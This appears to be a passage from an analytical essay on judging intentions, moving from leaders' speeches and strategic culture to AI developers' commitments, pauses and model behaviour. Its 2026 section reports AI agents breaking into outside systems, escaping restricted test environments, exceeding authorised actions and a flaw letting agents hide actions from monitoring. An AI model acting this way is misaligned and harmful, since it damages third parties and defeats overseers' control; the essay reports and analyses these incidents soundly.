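| Cooperativeness of own strategy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Control over events | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Putin sounded like a mainstream leader on most subjects, but he was far more hostile about terrorism. Dyson and Parent also infer that he is driven by a fear of chaos, based on his high control score and biographers' accounts of his time as a KGB officer in East Germany as it collapsed. The score is weak support for this, because a leader who often describes what his government has done will score high on control even if he is boasting.

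### Whether the scores predict anything

The method assumes that what leaders say reflects what they think, and that what they think influences what they do.

Researchers can test whether a leader's public speech reflects their thinking only when their private words become available. Dyson and Parent cite a comparison of Saddam Hussein's public and private speech, which was possible because American forces captured recordings of his meetings. He was about as hostile in private as in public, although he spoke in less black-and-white terms. This gives some support to inferring leaders' views from their public speech, but it is a single case, and he may have been performing for his ministers too. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was more belligerent in private than his public reputation for restraint would suggest.

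Most leaders have speechwriters, so a speech may not reflect the leader's own beliefs. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, deal with this by treating a president's speeches as evidence of the whole administration's beliefs. That is reasonable for predicting policy, but less so if one person may overrule everybody else. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's Operational Code*, compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and concluded that the spontaneous ones were a better guide to his personal predispositions. Donald Trump's written messages also differ significantly from his interviews and tweets, according to *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024).

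The problem seems smaller for Putin. Dyson and Parent found him only slightly more cooperative in prepared remarks, probably because these included speeches welcoming foreign leaders. Spontaneous remarks can also mislead, because a speaker may pick up the wording of the question.

Walker and his colleagues also tested whether beliefs predict actions. They scored twelve speeches by the first President Bush and eight by Clinton, using coders who had trained until they agreed on about 90% of judgements. (Such agreement shows that the coders applied the rules in the same way, but not that the rules measure beliefs.) They then used the same scale to score newspaper reports of how the United States treated its opponents in four conflicts. In the two most one-sided conflicts, the presidents behaved very differently:

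| Average score of US moves | After a cooperative move by the opponent | After a hostile move |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, Panama | −5.00 | −3.56 |
| Clinton, Haiti | +0.40 | −10.07 |

Against weaker opponents, Clinton's administration responded to what the opponent did, while Bush's was hostile whatever the opponent did. Against the stronger opponents in the Persian Gulf and Bosnia, neither administration's behaviour depended significantly on the opponent's last move. Walker and colleagues conclude that a president's beliefs matter most when other constraints are weak.

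The evidence for this is thin. The two presidents' scores were very similar, and Bush's own strategy scored as slightly more cooperative (0.78 against 0.73). Walker and colleagues describe him as less cooperative and less flexible because of three of their sixteen indices, including his preference for promising rewards over giving them. The presidents also faced different opponents, so the contrast could reflect differences between Panama and Haiti. Walker and colleagues found no significant difference in how hostile the opponents were, but they had no data on relations before each president took office. They also did not make a forecast, since the speeches came from the same years as the conflicts.

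Russia's interventions in Ukraine are closer to a forecasting test. Putin's score for the friendliness of the United States, the European Union and NATO fell from 0.54 before 2014 to 0.22 in 2014–2016. But Dyson and Parent found that the fall came after Russia intervened in Ukraine in February 2014, so anyone watching the index would have had no warning. They take the timing as evidence that Putin was an opportunist who complained about NATO afterwards to justify himself. The timing does count against the idea that he had been openly hostile for years, but a strategist who hid his hostility until he was ready would have produced the same scores.

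Thiers, in *The psychology of war*, scored two speeches that Putin made in February 2022, at the time of the full-scale invasion, and found his view of the world drastically more hostile than in 2000–2016. She chose those speeches because until then Moscow had denied planning to invade, and Putin openly presented his intentions in them. But a leader can hardly justify a war without hostile verbs, so the score adds little to what a listener would already have understood. It would have been more useful to score his speeches from the previous autumn.

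### Strategic culture

Other scholars look beyond the leaders to the institutions that trained them. In 1977 Jack Snyder wrote a study for RAND, *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, about whether the Soviet Union would keep a nuclear war limited. American planners tended to assume that Soviet leaders would reason as they did, an error known as *mirror imaging*. Snyder thought that Soviet officers had learned different ideas about nuclear war and might not follow American rules. He defined *strategic culture* as the ideas, emotional responses and habits of behaviour that a country's strategists acquire from one another. Graham (2014), in *Redefining Strategic Culture*, notes that researchers have since struggled to agree on a definition.

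Snyder's definition includes habits of behaviour, which is a problem if culture is supposed to explain behaviour. An analyst could say that a country builds missiles because its culture is aggressive, and then cite the missiles as evidence of that aggressive culture. This explanation is circular and would fit any country with missiles. Johnston (2023) observes in *Caveat Emptor* that the first generation of scholars defined strategic culture as "modes of thought and action with respect to force". If action is part of culture, no action can count as evidence against a cultural explanation.

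Alastair Iain Johnston had tried to avoid this in *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of China under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). He examined ideas and behaviour separately:

1. He read the Seven Military Classics, a set of ancient Chinese texts on strategy, to see whether they ranked the available strategies in a consistent order.
2. He read the advice that Ming officials gave the emperor about the Mongols, to see whether they used the same ranking.
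3. He compared the ranking with what the Ming did.

Johnston found two sets of ideas. According to the Confucian one, a well-governed state could usually win over its enemies without force. He called the other *parabellum*, from the Latin saying that those who want peace should prepare for war. On this view, conflict is constant and force works, so a state should attack when it is strong enough. The Ming mostly acted in line with *parabellum*, and were more aggressive when they were stronger. Officials used Confucian language largely to justify decisions. An observer who had read only the Confucian texts would have expected a much more peaceful empire.

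This is good evidence that an observer should check a culture's noblest texts against its conduct. It is weaker evidence that culture caused the conduct, because a state might attack its enemies when strong and placate them when weak, whatever its culture. Johnston argued that the Ming had learned to think this way, but he accepted that very different societies may share the same outlook. If they do, knowing that a state is Chinese doesn't help much to predict what it will do.

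A similar argument about China continues today. In an exchange of letters in International Security, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) dispute an article that used Chinese statements to argue that Beijing's intentions hadn't changed. One of their objections is that even if China's goals are constant, it has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown.

Cultural explanations can also turn into stereotypes. NSI, a research firm that published a summary of a talk by Johnston, gives the examples of Americans who think China excels at deception and long-term thinking, and Chinese who think America is hegemonic. The American stereotype is especially hard to correct, because someone who believes it can dismiss a friendly act as part of the deception. Johnston advises remembering that a society probably has several strategic cultures at once. An analyst then has to say which one the current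 leaders follow, and why.

### Ideology and regime type

Mark Haas argues in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that leaders judge one another by how far apart their ideologies are. Leaders who want very different kinds of society expect conflict and fear that the other side's ideas will spread to their own country. Those with similar ideologies expect their aims to be compatible. For example, Western leaders became less afraid of the Soviet Union in the late 1980s as Mikhail Gorbachev adopted more liberal ideas at home.

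John Owen makes a related argument about regime type in *Liberal Peace, Liberal War* (1997). Liberals believe that people everywhere want safety and prosperity and that free peoples have no good reason to fight each other. Elections and open debate help them restrain leaders who disagree. This keeps the peace only if each side recognises the other as liberal. In 1898 Spain had an elected parliament, but many Americans saw it only as a monarchy, and the two countries went to war.

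Rosato replies that a state's domestic characteristics aren't a reliable basis for judging its intentions. For example, China and the Soviet Union were both communist, but they fought on their border in 1969, and Mao received President Nixon in Beijing in 1972. The United States, a democracy, helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Regular elections also make a democracy's future intentions harder to know.

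The Chinese and Soviet leaders had come to disagree about what communism required, and someone could cite this in defence of Haas. But that defence brings back the problem of circular explanation. If analysts treat every quarrel between communist states as evidence that their ideologies had drifted apart, no quarrel can count against the theory. To avoid this, they would need to measure the ideological gap before the quarrel began.

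Haas and Owen exchanged views with Rosato, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). They disagree partly about how much certainty to demand. Rosato asks whether states can be *confident* of each other's intentions, and neither ideology nor regime type seems to be strong enough evidence for that. But democracies have fought each other far less often than other pairs of states. Even if nobody is sure why, that is a good reason to start with lower odds that one democracy plans to attack another.

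### The culture of AI companies

An observer can read AI founders' essays for rules of action, as Leites read Lenin. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop AI progress but people can steer it. That answers George's question about control over history, and suggests that Amodei would see little point in Anthropic stopping alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered George's question about timing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive fairly soon but develop slowly from there, with companies releasing weaker systems along the way so that society could adapt.

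Both men may be sincere. But their beliefs give them reason to build and sell AI systems, which a company that cared only about growth would do anyway. A belief is more informative when it gives a company reason to do something unprofitable. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first. But OpenAI had no commercial product then and little to lose by making this commitment, so the charter is better evidence of what its founders believed at the time than of what the company would do now.

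Johnston's method suggests checking whether managers use the charter when they make decisions, or only when they explain them to outsiders. It also suggests checking whether the company becomes less cautious as its commercial position changes, much as the Ming became more aggressive when they were strong. Without such checks, an analyst can easily attribute a model's early release to the company's reckless culture, then cite the release as proof of that culture.

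Shared beliefs don't stop AI companies from competing, just as communism didn't keep the peace between the Soviet Union and China. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Both companies warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but each has raced to build more capable models than the other.

A company's hiring makes its employees' beliefs harder to interpret as evidence of its aims. A company that describes AI as dangerous will attract researchers who agree, so their sincerity may show only that it recruits well. It may also have hired them for their skills and given them no say over releases. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development. These workers struggled to get ethics prioritised over product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the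 relationships they relied on. Raising concerns carried considerable personal risk. The study covers technology companies generally, not only frontier developers, but it shows that employees' values can have little effect on what their employer does.

Employees can still constrain a company if it can't easily replace them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within days. The letter showed that the staff had power, but not what they wanted to use it for. Some may have trusted Altman's judgement about AI. But many also owned shares they hoped to sell in a deal that his dismissal had put at risk, and others may not have wanted to be among the few who refused to sign.

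Resigning usually means giving up more than signing a statement does. When Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He knew the company well and was giving up a senior job, so this is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint. But he was only one person, his team had been competing for resources, and he soon joined Anthropic, a rival. Public resignations are also a biased sample, because contented employees seldom publish their reasons for staying. Criticism can be underrepresented too. Until that month, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares, so the silence of earlier leavers was hardly evidence that they were satisfied.

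### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed as companies. Such an endorsement makes it harder to tell what the employees think. An employee who signs before their employer has taken a position risks annoying their manager, while one who signs after the employer's endorsement risks very little and may even be trying to please. The dates of the signatures therefore help in judging whether they reflect the employees' own views.

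The number of signatures on a staff letter means little without the number of people who could have signed. If 300 people at a company of 5,000 sign, the other 4,700 may disagree, or they may be afraid, busy or unaware of the letter. People who organise and sign such letters tend to care more about the subject than their colleagues do, so they aren't a random sample of the staff.

The endorsements are weaker evidence about the employers. A company might endorse a letter like this because it would slow down if its rivals did, because it hopes regulators will slow its rivals down, or because it doesn't want to lose the researchers who signed. Each motive makes an endorsement likely, but they lead to different behaviour when a rival is about to pull ahead. The endorsement does count against the possibility that the managers oppose a slower pace so strongly that they would refuse to support one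 publicly. It also gives employees something to quote if the company later lobbies against slowing down.

The order of events could show who was influencing whom. If managers resisted the letter until hundreds of employees had signed it, the managers' eventual endorsement would suggest that staff could push the company towards caution. If managers encouraged the letter from the start, the signatures would be less informative about the staff and more informative about the message the company wanted to send.

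A letter asking one company to slow down while its rivals carried on would be a harder test for both the company and its employees. Employees who own shares would be signing against their financial interests, and if the company endorsed the letter, it would have to either fall behind or visibly break its word.

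## Judging a developer by its promises, structure and spending

Developers rarely break their word that visibly. A company is more likely to keep part of a promise, or to rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. Outsiders then have to work out what they can infer about its intentions from the difference between its words and its conduct.

### Two product releases and a quarrel

CSET's 2023 report on costly signals includes an early attempt to judge developers this way, comparing two companies that both claimed to take safety seriously. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, a stronger model, with a "system card" describing the model's risks. Anthropic had built its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT's release, but held it back until another company had released something similar.

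CSET thought OpenAI's system card did little to show a commitment to safety, because the rush that ChatGPT set off had overshadowed it. CSET found Anthropic's delay more convincing. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes CSET's conclusion that Anthropic had shown a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". CSET classed the revenue Anthropic lost by waiting as an installment cost, because Anthropic could not recover it later.

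Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the delay clearly hurt Anthropic's business by losing it the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But he could only have known that afterwards, and a delay is evidence of restraint only if managers expected it to hurt. In 2022, few people expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly. If Anthropic's managers expected modest sales, a company with little interest in safety might have waited too, to save on servers or improve the product. Anthropic also released Claude once a rival had gone first, so the delay shows at most that it didn't want to start a race, not that it would drop out of one.

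When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, people on an AI forum argued about whether it had broken a promise not to push the technology forward. A participant in the thread *Anthropic AI made the right call* summarised the evidence. One early investor had said that Amodei promised him Anthropic wouldn't "meaningfully advance the frontier". Others remembered senior staff privately giving them a similar impression, but nobody had quotes. The participant didn't think Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments. A company that wanted goodwill without an obligation would have reason to leave such a promise unwritten, but an honest misunderstanding would leave the same evidence.

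CSET's comparison also caused a quarrel at OpenAI, because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) relays a New York Times report that Sam Altman told her the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was scrutinising the company. Toner replied that it was an academic paper. Altman wrote to colleagues that even a little criticism from a director could do a lot of damage.

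The Decoder, citing a New Yorker account from a source familiar with the events, reports that Altman then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared these conversations, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. The board dismissed him that November.

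The quarrel is weak evidence about Altman's attitude to safety, because a chief executive whose company is under scrutiny would object to a director's published criticism whether or not it was fair. The quarrel does suggest that he thought the company's reputation for safety was worth defending, and a company that values such a reputation has a reason to influence what evidence outsiders see about its safety.

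### Scoring companies against their commitments

CSET chose which decisions to compare, and a different choice might have favoured OpenAI. Scoring companies against a fixed list of promises avoids this problem. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their parameters from theft, and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024.

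They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. For each indicator, a company got a 1 if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what it promised, and a 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed at least ten months after the others. The companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

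Some of the individual results show what the totals can hide:

| Promise | Companies that passed | Why the result is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | companies would do this anyway, to sell them |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images (four indicators) | 14 passed all four | half of the 16 companies don't make such models, and most of those passed automatically |
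| Share information with the government | 2 | testimony to Congress and dealings with investigators didn't count |
| Give power to trust and safety teams | 2 | the commitment doesn't define "empowering" |
| Detect threats from insiders | 1 | a company may keep its defences secret |

A score of zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

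How much a zero should count against a company therefore depends on the promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies that test their models for safety would publish proof, and that 20% of those that don't would publish something that passed as proof. Then 10% of the companies that test would be silent, compared with 80% of those that don't. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.125, so silence would lower a 50% belief that a company runs the tests to 11%. For insider threats, suppose that only 20% of companies with a good detection programme would describe it, and that 5% of the others would publish something that passed as a description. Silence would then lower a 50% belief that a company has a good programme only to 46%, yet the scorecard treats the two zeros as equal.

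A pass can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also left out leaks and press reports, which was fair to the companies but excluded much of the evidence they didn't control. OpenAI scored highest in a year when Jan Leike resigned from the company, saying that safety had taken a back seat.

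We also can't tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score means that a company promised what it was doing anyway, and is poor evidence of what it would do against its own interests.

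In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The second promise is much harder to check, because the companies set the thresholds themselves and none of them would have to act on it until a model came close to a threshold.

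### Anthropic's promise to pause

Eight months before it signed the Seoul commitments, Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's "if-then" rules, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

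Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of how the policy has changed:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | first version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | allows six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | drops the promise to pause and adds public goals and regular risk reports |
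| 3.1 | April 2026 | says that Anthropic remains free to pause if it thinks it should |

Anthropic found that it had finished some evaluations three days late, and in 2024 it responded by relaxing the rule on when they were due. It did disclose the delay and several other lapses itself, which suggests that somebody was checking compliance.

The 2025 change is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a standard to correct it or because the company was about to miss it.

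#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

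Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It therefore says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. But Anthropic promises to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

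#### What the critics thought

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would now decide for itself whether its arguments for releasing a model were reasonable. He still preferred this to Anthropic silently breaking the commitments later.

Other critics disputed what Anthropic had promised. An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company could always revise its policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The insider conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A commenter on the post replied that the old text had been presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. Outside specialists had also read it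 as a real promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

#### Changed aim, changed circumstances or cheap promise

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could carry out cyberattacks. It gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could prepare before others had similar models, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. This is some evidence that Anthropic still cared about safety, because if it had stopped, it would probably have become less cautious in other ways as well.

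Cynics thought Anthropic withheld Mythos as marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises their question of why, if Mythos is so dangerous, Anthropic released Fable, a related model, and fought a government that was restricting AI as Anthropic had asked. The article still finds Anthropic's actions understandable. The release of Fable is also weaker evidence against Anthropic than it seems, because the plan for Mythos was to give defenders a head start, which assumes that such abilities will eventually spread. Withholding Mythos would be surprising from a company that had lost interest in safety, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's aims stayed the same.

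Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because its circumstances changed, which is partly true, since it couldn't have known in 2023 how American politics would turn out. But by its own account it recognised from the start that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. Anthropic also writes in version 3.4 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, so we can't tell whether it would have kept it.

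The promise also demanded little of Anthropic at the time. The models that would have required the strictest safeguards were several generations away, and Anthropic had left the safety levels for them largely undefined. When the policy did require something, at ASL-3, the company built filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and says the cost was reasonable. So the policy was decent evidence that Anthropic would adopt affordable safeguards, but not good evidence that the company would stop alone while rivals overtook it, which is what the regulator wants to know.

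The most plausible reading is that Anthropic's aims changed little, and that it had always meant something more conditional than it wrote. Dropping the promise openly is mild evidence of its honesty. Because the tests were ambiguous, a company that only wanted to look safe could easily have kept the wording and decided that each new model hadn't quite reached the threshold.

A better test would come if competitors adopted the industry-wide recommendations. If Anthropic then found reasons not to, its argument about acting alone would look like an excuse. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests watching whether Anthropic will make real sacrifices to follow a rule it has come to think is silly, a test that doesn't depend on competitors. He also thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release.

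### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

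The cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, but Help Net Security reports no total, only OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In a later post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

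OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

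Anthropic also paused some of its work. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies had good reasons to pause even if they cared nothing about the public. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems could lead to lawsuits, frighten customers and encourage politicians to pass new laws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could bring a complaint. The pauses therefore do little to distinguish concern for the public from self-protection, though they are good evidence that OpenAI would stop training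 in some circumstances. They also hurt each company less than they might have, because a close rival was partly stopped at around the same time.

A company can also appear restrained because a government has intervened. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI reportedly limited its release of the GPT-5.6 models that summer because the US government asked it to. An observer who didn't know about the request could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI limited the release out of its own caution.

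In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up the sales, but businesses may not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI could also keep using the model to speed up its own research, in which case it would have lost revenue without slowing down.

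That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, but the other two require nothing of it until others agree. The essay is consistent with the revised policy, which also says that Anthropic can't slow down alone. But a company could also have written it to hold back competitors or to influence regulation it expected.

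Later conduct would help to separate these explanations:

| Decision | Known cost | Explanation other than caution | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | two weeks of some training, and other delays | fear of lawsuits after the break-in | whether it pauses over a danger that has harmed nobody outside the company |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training | fear of new laws | whether it lets outsiders check its repairs |
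| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | sales of one model | the product wasn't good enough | whether it also stops using the model for its own research |
| Anthropic's August pause | several weeks of some training and tests | fear of lawsuits | whether it keeps the restrictions when a rival releases a stronger model |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | little until others agree | slowing down competitors | whether Anthropic supports a limit that would hurt it more than its rivals |

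There is already a little evidence on outside checks. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A company that wants only to appear safe takes a risk by letting critics look for such flaws. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times.

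### Boards, lobbying and budgets

A company can also give somebody else the power to hold it to its promises. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and that it must approve the reviewers. Giving trustees such power is better evidence of a company's goals than a promise if they would use it against the managers' wishes. But formal power can be misleading. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days because the staff and Microsoft supported him. An observer learns most about such a body from a decision that the managers opposed but had to accept.

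Lobbying is useful evidence because companies often do it out of public view, where they have less reason to say things for show. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI. A month later Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to weaken its AI law, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 weren't high-risk in themselves. Someone could sincerely want licences for far more powerful future systems and think that GPT-3 didn't need such strict rules, so the lobbying doesn't prove hypocrisy. It would have been more revealing if OpenAI had privately opposed the kind of licensing that Altman supported in public.

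American lobbying records are less helpful. Companies must report how much they spend and which bills or issues they lobby on, but not which side they take. OpenAI's reported federal spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, which shows that it cared more about what the federal government did, but not what it wanted the government to do. It can be just as hard to tell who lobbied for a particular change. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House says the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbyists got it shortened. Lobbying for the shorter period would be strong evidence against the sincerity of a company that had publicly called for stronger testing, but an observer can't hold it against any particular company without knowing who lobbied.

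Few reliable figures exist for the share of its resources that a developer devotes to safety, and no accounting standard defines "safety". OpenAI's extra monitoring, for example, protects the public from its agents but also the company from lawsuits.

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. OpenAI hadn't specified how much computing power the team would get each year, so it could have argued that most was still to come. But a company that meant to keep the promise would have had little reason to keep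 refusing the team's requests, so the reported refusals are stronger evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the shortfall.

Contracts are sometimes easier to check than budgets. On 5 June 2026, according to Chatham House, a national security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company that keeps such limits now gives up government business, and outsiders can estimate how much from published contract records. Because keeping the limits costs the company money, it is evidence that the company objects to certain uses of its models. But a company could refuse to help with weapons and still build more powerful models as fast as it can.

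## What an AI system's behaviour reveals about its developer

Outsiders can also study the AI models a developer makes. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer, but outsiders can't question a company's directors this way. When a model praises one government or refuses to discuss a massacre, its developer may have wanted it to, and people often conclude that this is the reason. But a model's answers also depend on many things its developer didn't choose.

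### From a company's aims to a model's answers

Suppose Tarnbrook's directors want a chatbot that treats all political parties evenly. Their staff write a *specification*, a document describing how the model should behave. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue any document but is a poor assistant. In *post-training*, Tarnbrook trains it further on sample answers, and on scores that people or other models give its responses. Finally, whoever offers the model to the public gives it standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, and may add filters that block some questions or answers.

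Any of these steps can produce behaviour the directors didn't intend. The specification may not explain what "evenly" means. Most of the training text may come from one country, or the people scoring answers may prefer those that agree with them. A customer who builds an app on the model may tell it to favour one party.

An observer sees only the answers and has to work backwards. If a Chinese chatbot refuses to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, there are at least five possible explanations:

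| Explanation | How it would produce the refusal | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer wanted it | managers want to protect the Communist Party's reputation | the model goes further than regulators ask, in ways that help the Party |
| It came from the data | the training text says little about the killings | the base model also fails to answer |
| A law requires it | the company would lose its licence otherwise | rival companies' models refuse the same questions, and models from before the law don't |
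| Training caused it by accident | the model learned to avoid one topic and also avoids similar ones | it refuses harmless questions too |
| A later deployer added it | the app's owner installed a filter | the refusal disappears when somebody runs the model without the app |

Several of these can be true at once. A company that obeys a censorship law intends its model to refuse, but that is weak evidence of what the company would do without the law.

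### Whether models share their makers' politics

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They had each model describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate how positive the description was on a five-point scale. They used this method instead of asking the models for their opinions because the answers to such questions change with the wording. They ran the tests in late 2024, in up to six languages per model.

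American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. This comparison changes both the developer and the language, and Buyl and colleagues found that the two are hard to separate. For example, YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may have shaped its answers regardless of what the company wanted.

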